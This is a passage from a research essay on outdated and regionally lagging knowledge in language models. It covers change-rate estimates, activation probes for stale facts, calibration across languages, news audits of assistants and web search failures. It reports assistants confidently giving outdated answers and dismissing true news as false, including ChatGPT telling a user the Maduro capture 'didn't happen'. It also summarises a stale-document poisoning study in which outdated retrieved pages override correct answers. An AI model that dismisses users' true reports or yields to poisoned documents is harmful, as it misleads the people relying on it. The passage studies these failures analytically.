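Sparse records also make change look slower than it is. Grimes and Ford (2008), in *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates*, explain that a crawler can detect only whether a page differs from its last copy, so several changes between two visits count as one. Suppose Tarsene's ministers are listed only every two years, and over eight years the name for one post changes in three of the four intervals. Dividing three changes by eight years gives a rate of 0.375 a year. A correction that Grimes and Ford take from Cho and Garcia-Molina estimates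 the changes per interval as −ln((unchanged intervals + 0.5)/(all intervals + 0.5)). This gives −ln(1.5/4.5), or about 1.1 changes per interval, which is 0.55 a year. If the model's knowledge is two years old, the correction lowers the confidence it should have that the same minister still holds the post from 0.47 to 0.33.

Some facts have almost no recorded history. For newly discovered pages, Grimes and Ford start from the distribution of change rates among other pages and let each page's own record gradually outweigh it. For a post in Tarsene, a model could start from how often the same post changes hands in many other countries.

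Uncertainty about the rate can justify more confidence that a fact still holds. Suppose Tarsene's rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year. The average is still 0.5, but the chance that a two-year-old name holds is the average of exp(−0.2) and exp(−1.8), which is 0.49. If the rate were known to be 0.5, the chance would be exp(−1), or 0.37.

### Should a country's name lower confidence?

The formula has no term for a country's name or reputation, so it does not teach a model to distrust whatever it knows about poor countries. Two of its terms, r and Δ, describe the model's own knowledge, and the third is a rate that often differs from what a country's reputation would suggest. Britain changed prime ministers five times between 2016 and 2024, while Teodoro Obiang, in power since 1979, remained president of Equatorial Guinea throughout. If a model's knowledge of both countries is equally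 old and was equally accurate, the model should be less sure who governs Britain.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer a similar complaint with an example about weather. A year in advance, an algorithm gives each of ten winter days an 80 per cent chance of rain in city A and 20 per cent in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A protests that the forecast treated her city's sunny days worse than B's, but nobody could have known a year ahead which of A's days would be sunny. Likewise, the model assigns a confidence of 0.37 to a minister of Tarsene who is still in office and 0.88 to one in Belmora, because it cannot tell which of Tarsene's ministers have stayed.

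The objection is valid against a cruder method, in which the model learns that its answers about Tarsene are often wrong and lowers its confidence in all of them. It would then doubt the name of the capital, which it knows well. The bank in the mortgage example makes the same mistake when it assigns everyone in a community the average. Starting from the rates of neighbouring countries carries some of the same risk, because a stable country in an unstable region would begin with too high a rate and might have too few records to correct it.

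An examiner could test whether a country's reputation affects a model's estimate by giving the model the same dated evidence and turnover history for a post in two countries, then asking how likely the last known holder is to still be in the post. If the answers differed when only the country's name changed, the model would be relying on something other than the age of its evidence and how often the post changes hands.

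## Whether models' confidence and internal states register outdated knowledge

Anyone using the formula for confidence has to supply the age of the model's knowledge and the rate at which the fact changes. It would be simpler if the model's own computations showed which answers had gone out of date, but its confidence hardly shows this. Elbadry and colleagues found a much better signal in the numbers a model computes internally, although their method would miss the errors that regional lag causes. Nobody seems to have compared such signals between countries, but several studies have compared confidence between languages or dialects and found it far less reliable in some than in others.

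### Reading a model's activations

Elbadry and colleagues took the dated histories of 1,342 facts from the April 2026 version of Wikidata. The facts concern heads of government (of countries and of states such as Pennsylvania), head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. From these histories they made 3,511 English questions, each about one year between 2010 and 2026, such as who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. They put the questions to six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and knowledge cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

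As a model processes a question, its layers compute thousands of numbers called activations. Elbadry and colleagues recorded these at the start of each answer, trained a linear classifier on the activations for 80 per cent of the facts, and tested it on the rest. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the fact has changed since the model's cutoff if the total is high.

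The results are AUROC scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question about a changed fact than to a randomly chosen question about an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

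One of the eleven uses token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favours one. Models often recall old names confidently, so flagging only high-entropy answers missed 55 per cent of the outdated names, and 31 per cent of them had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

Elbadry and colleagues then simulated an assistant that can check only 20 per cent of its answers. The table gives each method's average AUROC and the share of changed facts it found.

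| How the assistant chooses what to check | AUROC | Changed facts found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.87 | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 0.71 | 49% |
| Token entropy | 0.53 | 45% |
| Agreement in meaning between repeated answers | 0.54 | 24% |
| At random | 0.50 | 20% |

The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. With an AUROC of 0.53, token entropy should find little more than a fifth of the changed facts, but the reported figure is 45 per cent. The simulation results also imply that the models answered about 65 per cent of questions correctly before any checking, whereas the average was below 20 per cent in the study's counts of answers. The simulation may have used a different selection of questions.

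Wrong answers about changed facts aren't always outdated. Across the six models, about 72 per cent of them matched nobody in the record, and many of these were probably fabricated. A separate test on four models counted only errors that named a real former holder. With the same budget, the classifier found 66 per cent of these errors, while the best of nine methods based on confidence or correctness found 34 per cent.

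### How a model can carry a signal about changes it never saw

A model can learn which facts tend to change, even though it cannot learn about an event from text written before it happened. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 7 billion parameters on 35 kinds of fact, some fixed (such as a person's birthplace) and some changeable. Classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished the two with 74 to 89 per cent accuracy, even for kinds of fact absent from the classifiers' training data. A classifier that used only the wording of the question was 60 to 64 per cent accurate.

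The models were also less confident about changeable facts. Llama 2 gave its answers an average probability of 0.55 for fixed facts with one right answer and 0.28 for changeable ones. The chat version's averages were 0.88 and 0.79. Post-training seems to have removed most of this gap, which could have served as a warning that an answer might be outdated.

Elbadry and colleagues' classifier also works within each kind of fact, with an AUROC of 0.93 for heads of government and 0.92 for coaches, so the kind of fact is not the whole explanation. The classifier may detect how often each post changes hands. The past-rate method in the table uses this frequency directly, with the same exponential formula that search engines use for web pages. On the 92 per cent of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, this method scored 0.71 and the classifier scored 0.91. On the other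 8 per cent, the formula sets the rate to zero and cannot rank the questions, while the classifier scored 0.78. But the method ignores election dates and doesn't use rates from similar posts, so a better baseline might close part of the gap.

Many changes are also foreseeable. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023, four months after the model's cutoff. But at the cutoff Wolf was in his second and final term, and newspapers had covered the race to succeed him for months. The model could have learned that Wolf would be out of office by 2024 and still have given his name.

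One result fits this explanation. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the holders' names appear near a year or a word such as "former" or "until" in Dolma, a public training corpus. The classifier's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. A more direct test would separate scheduled changes from sudden ones, such as those caused by deaths and coups. If the signal comes from foresight, the classifier should predict sudden changes no better than a good estimate of their rate would.

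Some models may have seen text from after their declared cutoffs, added in a later stage of training, as Pęzik and colleagues suspect. Elbadry and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

They favour another account, in which names compete as a model recalls an answer and the competition leaves a trace in the model's activations. To test this, they took the average difference between the activations behind outdated and correct answers about heads of government. Adding this difference to Llama 2's activations made the outdated name less likely, but it had similar effects on correct and fabricated answers. The difference also has almost nothing in common with the pattern the classifier uses. The experiment is therefore evidence that names compete, but it doesn't explain how the classifier detects change.

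### The year in the question

A classifier could also do well by using the year in the question, since a question about 2026 is much more likely to involve a change since the cutoff than one about 2015. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the classifier only on years after each model's cutoff. This gave the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for questions about all years. The year could still help a little, since a post has had more time to change hands by 2026 than by 2023. But deleting words about time from the questions lowered average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the classifier probably does not depend heavily on them.

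Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models the same questions about posts whose holders had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge.

That conclusion is doubtful because each model had its own classifier. Llama 2's classifier learned to label a 2023 change as after the cutoff, while the classifier for a model with a 2024 cutoff learned to label it as before. The scores could differ in this way even if the two models had identical activations. Some pairs also share almost 1,000 questions, more than a fifth of the dataset, so the test presumably includes facts from the classifiers' training. A cleaner test would use Llama 2's activations to predict which facts changed after the newer model's cutoff. If those predictions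 were as accurate as ones made from the newer model's activations, the signal would not depend on where a model's knowledge ends.

### Why the classifier would miss regional lag

The classifier predicts changes after the declared cutoff, but regional lag causes errors about changes before it. In the invented case, Senna replaced Dubo in December 2023 and the model's declared cutoff is January 2026. Under Elbadry and colleagues' scheme, the fact counts as unchanged since the cutoff. Training therefore pushes the classifier to give Tarsene a low score, even though the model's answer is three years out of date.

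Elbadry and colleagues tested answers like "Dubo" to check that the classifier was not just reacting to old names. In all six models, such answers scored well below zero on average, while old names for posts that had changed since the cutoff scored above zero on average. This is a success for their purpose, but an assistant that relied on the classifier would probably warn the user that Harte may no longer govern Belmora and say nothing about Dubo.

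A developer could instead train a classifier to recognise any answer that used to be true but no longer is, regardless of when it changed. The published data already include the date each person left office. It is not yet known whether activations contain enough information for this, because a model whose training data about Tarsene end in 2023 may have no sign that anything happened afterwards. Its activations could still reflect that its latest dated passages about Tarsene are old.

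Elbadry and colleagues break their results down by kind of fact and by amount of text, but not by country. The classifier's lower score on facts with few dated mentions suggests that it would work less well for countries like Chad. That weakness would come from sparse coverage and wouldn't show whether the model's knowledge of Chad is older. Gaps in Wikidata could add to the problem. If nobody has entered a change of minister, the classifier would learn to give a low score to the kind of government post that needs a warning.

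The classifier carries over to new kinds of fact to some extent. When Elbadry and colleagues trained it on the four original kinds and tested it on 14 others, including titles and corporate subsidiaries, its average AUROC was 0.79. They have not yet tested larger models or other languages. Since the method needs a model's activations, only the developer could apply it to a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.

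### What models claim to know

Someone who can't inspect a model's internal states can instead ask it whether it knows the answer. Qian and colleagues did this with their dated American financial facts, offering each possible value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the main set of questions correctly but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the facts. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61 per cent right, compared with about 27 per cent expected by chance.

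GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of every fact from after September 2024, which is both its declared cutoff and the point where its accuracy falls. But Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance and much nearer its declared cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe to be their cutoff, not where their knowledge ends. The study did not test whether this holds for individual countries, but if it does, a model would claim to know Tarsene's government up to its declared cutoff.

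Newer models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8 per cent of the time and was wrong 21.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5 declined 1.7 per cent of the time and was wrong 43.2 per cent. *MSQA* includes only questions whose answers don't change, so these errors reflect gaps in the models' knowledge rather than outdated knowledge.

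### African languages at equal difficulty

A model's confidence can be useful in one language and nearly useless in another, but the reason is unclear. Grimbly tested seven models on 500 multiple-choice questions that human translators had put into 16 African languages. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models were also only half as accurate in the African languages, and confidence may be less informative on hard questions in any language.

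Grimbly tried two ways of allowing for this. He first kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages, and the gap almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth, confidence in English was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. He then grouped the questions by how often other models got the English version wrong. When he compared the languages within each group, between 54 and 91 per cent of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every group, so it's unclear from this comparison whether their confidence is weaker in those languages or the questions are harder for them.

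A comparison of countries would face the same problem. If models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well for Chad than for France, that could be because questions about Chad are harder for them. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for question difficulty, and a comparison of countries could do the same.

The models could answer only 7.6 per cent of these questions at their English error rate, partly because their confidence ranked the answers poorly. With perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered 50.8 per cent. Low accuracy explains the rest of the shortfall.

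Confidence that models stated in words was even less reliable in the African languages, with a calibration error of 0.56, compared with 0.43 for confidence taken from the model's probabilities. In English the two errors were about equal. This matters because people rely heavily on confident wording (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*).

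Larger models did not close the gap. Accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 82 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter version in English, but only from 30 to 39 per cent in the African languages. The questions, on subjects such as geography and elementary mathematics, are the same in every language, so the study compares languages rather than countries.

### Better confidence from earlier layers

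Some of the poor calibration outside English may arise in a model's last layers. *Beyond the Final Layer* tested eight model families on two sets of translated questions, one in 15 languages and the other in 122. On the 15-language set, Llama 3's calibration error was 4.6 per cent in English and averaged 23.1 per cent in the other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in all of the languages, including English.

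A model can have a low calibration error and still know little. Llama 3's calibration error was 8 per cent in Yoruba and 26 per cent in German. Yet it answered 44 per cent of the German questions correctly and only 27 per cent of the Yoruba ones, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

A model normally turns only its final layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. The researchers applied the same step to every earlier layer and measured how much probability each gave to the model's eventual answer. Calibration was best at the final layer in English but a few layers earlier in most other languages, perhaps because training mainly on English shapes the last layers. Averaging over the better layers for each language cut Llama 3's overall error from 22.4 to 6.0 per cent.

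This also improved how well Llama 3's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. Ordinary recalibration can't do that, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Aya's AUROC stayed at 0.68.

These gains would probably do little to reveal outdated facts. Three of the methods that Elbadry and colleagues compared also use a model's internal activations, though they use them to detect uncertainty or truth. These methods averaged only 0.53 to 0.56 at finding changed facts. Choosing layers by country instead of by language would be easy to try but would need questions with known answers for each country.

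### One language in five places

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing places, because all its questions are in Chinese. Local annotators in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia wrote 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions. In a Singaporean or Malaysian coffee shop, for example, the Chinese words for "kick a ball" can mean the chocolate drink Milo.

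On average, 11 models correctly answered 60.9 per cent of the questions for Taiwan, 58.1 per cent for mainland China, 54.2 per cent for Malaysia, 39.4 per cent for Hong Kong and 31.5 per cent for Singapore. People scored between 78 and 86 per cent in all five places. Singapore is rich, so national wealth does not guarantee that a model will understand local usage.

Zheng and colleagues report calibration mainly for GLM-4-32B, whose calibration error was 0.66 for Singapore and 0.21 for Hong Kong. They then lowered its confidence with temperature scaling, which makes a model less sure of all its answers without changing their order. At the strongest setting they tried, the error fell to 0.07 for Hong Kong but only to 0.42 for Singapore. A single correction for all five places would therefore leave the model far too confident about Singapore.

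Differences in accuracy may explain part of this. In the main test, GLM-4-32B got 39.8 per cent of the questions right for both places. At that accuracy, even complete confidence in every answer would produce a calibration error of only 0.60, so the model was probably less accurate on Singapore under the scoring used to measure calibration. The questions also test the meanings of words, which is a matter of coverage rather than freshness, since a model can misunderstand an order for Milo and still know who became prime minister last month.

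*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested how well models classify reports of conflict in Nigeria and Cameroon, and compared their calibration between the two countries. Recalibration lowered the models' Brier scores by an average of 17 per cent for Nigeria and 27 per cent for Cameroon, which suggests that their original confidence was further off for Cameroon. But the models were given each report, so they didn't have to recall anything about either country.

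## Outdated answers from assistants in use, and how far web search repairs them

Most assistants can now search the web, which lets them correct outdated facts without having to identify which ones are outdated. But the assistant has to run a search, find a current page, and rely on that page rather than an older one. Assistants still fail at all three steps, so regional lag also affects people whose assistants can search. Current pages are probably hardest to find for countries that few people write about.

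### The Pope, the chancellor and the head of NATO

In late May and early June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists asked about 3,100 questions in all, and the main results come from 2,709 answers to about 30 questions that every broadcaster asked. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of these answers, most often with the sources, and significant inaccuracies in 20 per cent. All four assistants were about equally inaccurate.

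The EBU lists outdated information among the most common errors but does not count it separately. On its web page, the EBU describes the inaccurate 20 per cent of answers as containing "hallucinated and/or outdated information", so that figure combines outdated answers with fabricated ones.

Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him. Several weeks later, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis when asked who the Pope was, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz chancellor of Germany and Jens Stoltenberg secretary general of NATO after both had left office. Copilot gave the 2024 result when asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, although the country had voted again a month earlier. The Decoder reported that in an earlier BBC study, ChatGPT described a Hamas leader as active months after his death.

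These errors are failures of search, not evidence of regional lag. Francis, Scholz and Stoltenberg all left office after the training data ended for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model could not have learned of their successors in training, however well its data covered Germany or the Vatican. Search failed on some of the most widely reported changes of office in the world. An assistant that misses a new pope will presumably also miss a new finance minister of Chad, because far fewer web pages could correct it.

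Searching the web does not always help an assistant give a current answer. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT's answer about the Pope came with two links, one of them to an irrelevant Wikipedia article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle. A user who saw the links would reasonably have assumed the answer was current.

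The assistants also almost never declined to answer, refusing 17 of the 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first round. The EBU cites a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search. Search seems to have made assistants more likely to answer without making them reliably current.

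On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent in six months, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the whole study in 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Why the EBU study cannot compare rich and poor countries

Results varied a good deal between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 per cent, and the share with significant inaccuracies from 8 to 40. Each broadcaster judged only about 120 answers, but chance doesn't explain all of this. If the true share were 45 per cent everywhere, 23 sets of 120 answers would typically spread over about 18 percentage points, not 41. (There are 23 sets because Yle tested both Finnish and Swedish.)

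Some of the spread may come from the journalists, because each set had its own judges. The EBU tried to make them apply the same standards, but a strict newsroom would still report more problems than a lenient one. The EBU warns that the study was not designed to compare countries or languages.

It would not have settled the question in any case. Sixteen of the 18 countries are in Europe, counting Georgia, the other two are Canada and the United States, and none is low-income. The shared questions covered the same subjects in different languages, mostly matters such as Donald Trump's tariffs, Elon Musk and NATO, so they don't show how answers vary with the country asked about. Broadcasters could add questions on local affairs, but these differed between countries, so they don't allow a comparison either.

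The language of an answer may affect how the assistants use sources. In the study, answers in English were more likely than the rest to link to at least one source. Georgia's broadcaster noted that the assistants mostly fell back on English summaries even when asked to use its own site.

### Two explanations of the Venezuela answers

Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, WIRED asked several assistants why the United States had invaded the country and captured him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of their answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media had misled the user. Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise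 and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025".

Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. They must have searched the web, since no model could have learned in training about an event a few hours old.

WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, told the magazine that such models are "inevitably stuck in the past".

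The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. Its CJR article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data cannot be the whole explanation. The Tow Center blames the automatic routing that decides which questions need a search, and argues that a company that advertises up-to-date answers has sold a defective product if its assistant doesn't search for a question like this. A Perplexity spokesman also described a routing problem, telling WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

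The Tow Center is right about the main point, since ChatGPT had the means to answer correctly and did not use them. But its test does not show that the routing is simply inconsistent. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after WIRED did and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem. If so, the correct answer on 5 January came from a repaired system. Two days of headlines may also have made ChatGPT more likely to search, or its search more likely to succeed.

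The two explanations also fit together, because a router has to estimate whether the model's own knowledge is good enough, and a model that names Maduro as president with high confidence gives little sign that it isn't. That confidence was justified by Venezuela's record alone. Leaving aside a two-day coup, the country had changed presidents once in the 25 years before September 2024, or 0.04 times a year. The formula for remembered facts gives a chance of about 95 per cent that Maduro was still in office 16 months later.

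The formula leaves out the question itself. People rarely ask why a president has been captured unless something has happened, so the question was strong evidence that the model's information was out of date. A sensible router would treat any question that contradicts the model's memory as a reason to search. The EBU found the same failure seven months earlier. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied in Finnish that they had not been, and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

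An assistant should also not accept everything the user implies. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues added one false detail to each of a set of questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading assistants that answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 per cent of these right, and one accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the four. Grok 4 scored best, although it detected only 59 per cent of the false details, because its searches often found the right facts anyway, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by two of the researchers.

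A surprising claim about Tarsene would be harder for an assistant to check than the one about Venezuela, because every large newspaper had reported Maduro's capture within hours. If a user asks why Tarsene's government has fallen and a search finds nothing, the assistant cannot tell whether the government is still in place or the search engine covers no source that reported its fall.

### How search performs across six news services

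Suzgun and colleagues offer the best evidence on how well assistants find recent news from different places. They collected stories from six BBC services on each of 14 days in February 2026 and had a language model write a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about them. The services were for the United States and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and readers of Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Six assistants with search on, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each question in the language of the service, usually within a day of the story.

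The assistants were right 88.9 to 91.3 per cent of the time on five of the services, including the African one. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that search could even out the differences between countries. A model whose knowledge of Senegal stops in 2022 can apparently still use search to answer questions about this morning's news from Dakar, at least when the BBC has covered it in French.

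Hindi was the exception, at 79.3 per cent, and every assistant did worst on it. The assistants read Hindi well but often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same subject. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but the assistant found an English trade site that gave 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. Assistants cited English Wikipedia more than any other source for Hindi questions. Part of the gap arises because the Hindi service carries more local, transport and education news, on which assistants do worse everywhere. But Hindi still trailed when Suzgun and colleagues compared only education stories.

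In this study, country and language changed together, so the results cannot separate the effect of India from the effect of Hindi. Language seems the more likely cause, because there is plenty of English text about India. Testing the same Indian stories in English would settle the question.

In over 70 per cent of the 1,497 errors, the assistant failed to find the right page. It found nothing useful in 38.8 per cent, and a related page with different details in 32.7 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues classified only 1.8 per cent as outdated information or confusion about dates. That figure probably understates the problem, because an answer taken from last year's article on the same subject could easily fall into the second group. Their examples of that group include figures for the wrong period.

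The high scores are also partly due to the test format, since many answers could be worked out from the wording or from general knowledge. With search off, the assistants tested still got 51 to 61 per cent right on events that none of them could have learned about in training, while blind guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 per cent.

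And the BBC is an easy source to search for. Its sites are prominent, and other outlets repeat its stories. That matters because the BBC bars many AI companies from its pages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, yet they got 90 and 85 per cent of the questions right, which means that they found the same facts elsewhere. If the only two recent reports of a cabinet reshuffle in Chad are on sites that keep AI companies out, an assistant that respects their wishes can search as often as it likes and still find last year's ministers. (All the questions also came from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the results towards English pages, as Stanford HAI notes.)

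### Finding the evidence and reading it

An older experiment separates the two tasks by region. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) had three models label statements from a revised version of Global-Liar as true, false or unclear. The models labelled each statement once from memory, once with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and once with the article the statement came from. The table shows the share of correct labels for the regions with the lowest and highest overall scores.

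| | From memory | With Wikipedia lookup | Given the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Africa | 43% | 19% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, North America | 75% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Africa | 66% | 24% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, North America | 97% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3, Africa | 67% | 58% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3, North America | 96% | 93% | 100% |

Given the right article, every model scored at least 97 per cent in every region, so the models had no special difficulty understanding text about Africa. When they had to find the evidence themselves, the gap between the two regions barely changed for GPT-4o, widened a little for Llama and widened from 31 to 50 points for Claude.

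Looking things up lowered the models' scores because Coelho and colleagues count "unclear" as wrong, and two of the models gave that answer far more often with Wikipedia. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 184 of the 600 statements from memory and for 396 with Wikipedia. Its definite answers were right 94 per cent of the time from memory and 97 per cent with Wikipedia. Claude's were right 92 per cent of the time both ways. The lookup therefore did not mislead these models. They answered "unclear" more often because they searched Wikipedia for evidence about viral rumours or local news items and found none.

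For a user in Nairobi, an assistant that declines to give a verdict is less helpful than one that gives a correct verdict, but much better than one that gives a false one. The EBU found that commercial assistants hardly ever declined. A product that searched, found nothing about Tarsene and said so would be working properly.

The regional gap in this experiment comes mainly from uneven coverage of countries. All the statements date from April 2017 to September 2023, before the three models' declared cutoffs, so none required news from after training. Wikipedia was also the only source, and it has thin coverage of the same countries that the training text covers thinly. A search of the whole web would presumably do better, though the experiment does not show by how much.

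### Old pages that override correct answers

Finding an outdated page doesn't help a model and can make its answer worse. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is Chevron deference, an American legal doctrine that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. For each case they wrote a short document giving the old position and another giving the new one. They then counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer after reading the old document, on questions it had answered correctly unaided.

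When given an outdated document with no instruction to trust it, a Llama model dropped 30 per cent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 per cent. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 66 and 75 per cent. Across four models and four subjects, the rate with this instruction ranged from 17 per cent for software to 91 per cent for medicine. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. When documents gave the new position, the models adopted it 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

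Putting a date on the document helped little. In each of 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question, so that the document was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models' answers hardly changed. When the researchers added a plain statement of when the old advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

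This is a problem for search because an old page cannot include the date when it will become outdated. An article from 2022 that calls Dubo prime minister gives at most its own date, so someone else has to publish a page saying that Dubo has left. A search about Belmora will return dozens of such later pages, but a search about Tarsene may return only the 2022 article and a government site that nobody has updated.

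In the real case of Guinea-Bissau's postponed presidential election, an assistant that searches in the first week of December 2026 will find months of articles with the old date and a few days of articles with the new one. The articles with the old date are also fairly recent, so a rule that preferred recent pages might not remove them.

Ahmed and colleagues tested such a rule, which ranked documents by recency as well as relevance. It reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make it favour the outdated page. They did not compare countries in their main results. It seems likely that web pages from poorer countries more often lack reliable dates, though nobody appears to have measured this. If so, the rule would help least in the countries where current pages are scarcest.

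### Public services and elections

Outdated answers do people the most harm when they concern rules on benefits, visas and voting. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes how its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The answers were often reliable, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

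Several models also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The English rule may be up to date, but it is the wrong answer for a Scottish user, so this is a problem of coverage rather than age. It happens even though the UK is one of the best-documented countries in the world.

Other audits also concern Britain. The Open Data Institute has built a benchmark of questions about British public services and reports high levels of inconsistency in the answers. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* covers the 2024 general election. Checking answers is comparatively easy in Britain because the government publishes most of the rules on one website. In a country where a ministry announces a new fee on the radio or on a notice at the office door, an auditor would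 need people there to check it, and a search engine might never find it.

### How much lag search would leave

A rough calculation shows how search might change a model's accuracy on Belmora and Tarsene. Without search, the model correctly names who holds a ministry 88 per cent of the time for Belmora and 37 per cent for Tarsene. Suppose a search finds a current page 95 per cent of the time for Belmora and 50 per cent for Tarsene, and otherwise finds only an outdated one. Suppose also, in line with Ahmed and colleagues' results, that the model answers correctly 98 per cent of the time after reading a current page, and that reading an outdated page makes it abandon 35 per cent of the answers it would have got right from memory.

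With web search, accuracy rises to 96 per cent for Belmora and to 61 per cent for Tarsene (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.65). This narrows the gap from 51 points to 35, but about two in five answers about Tarsene are still wrong, and these wrong answers now include a link.

On these assumptions, search can also make an assistant's answers worse. If search found a current page for Belmora less than about three quarters of the time, the model would do better to rely on memory, because outdated pages would introduce more errors than current pages would correct. For Tarsene the threshold is about 18 per cent, so search can help with a country the model remembers badly even when most of the pages it finds are outdated.

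The most important number here, the chance of finding a current page, is invented. An examiner could measure it by rerunning the officeholder test for regional lag with search on and recording, for each question, whether the assistant searched, which pages it opened and how old they were. A wrong answer would suggest a problem with the routing if the assistant hadn't searched, with the search engine or the web itself if it had read only old pages, and with the model if it had read a current page.

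## How an assistant should tell the user that its knowledge may be old

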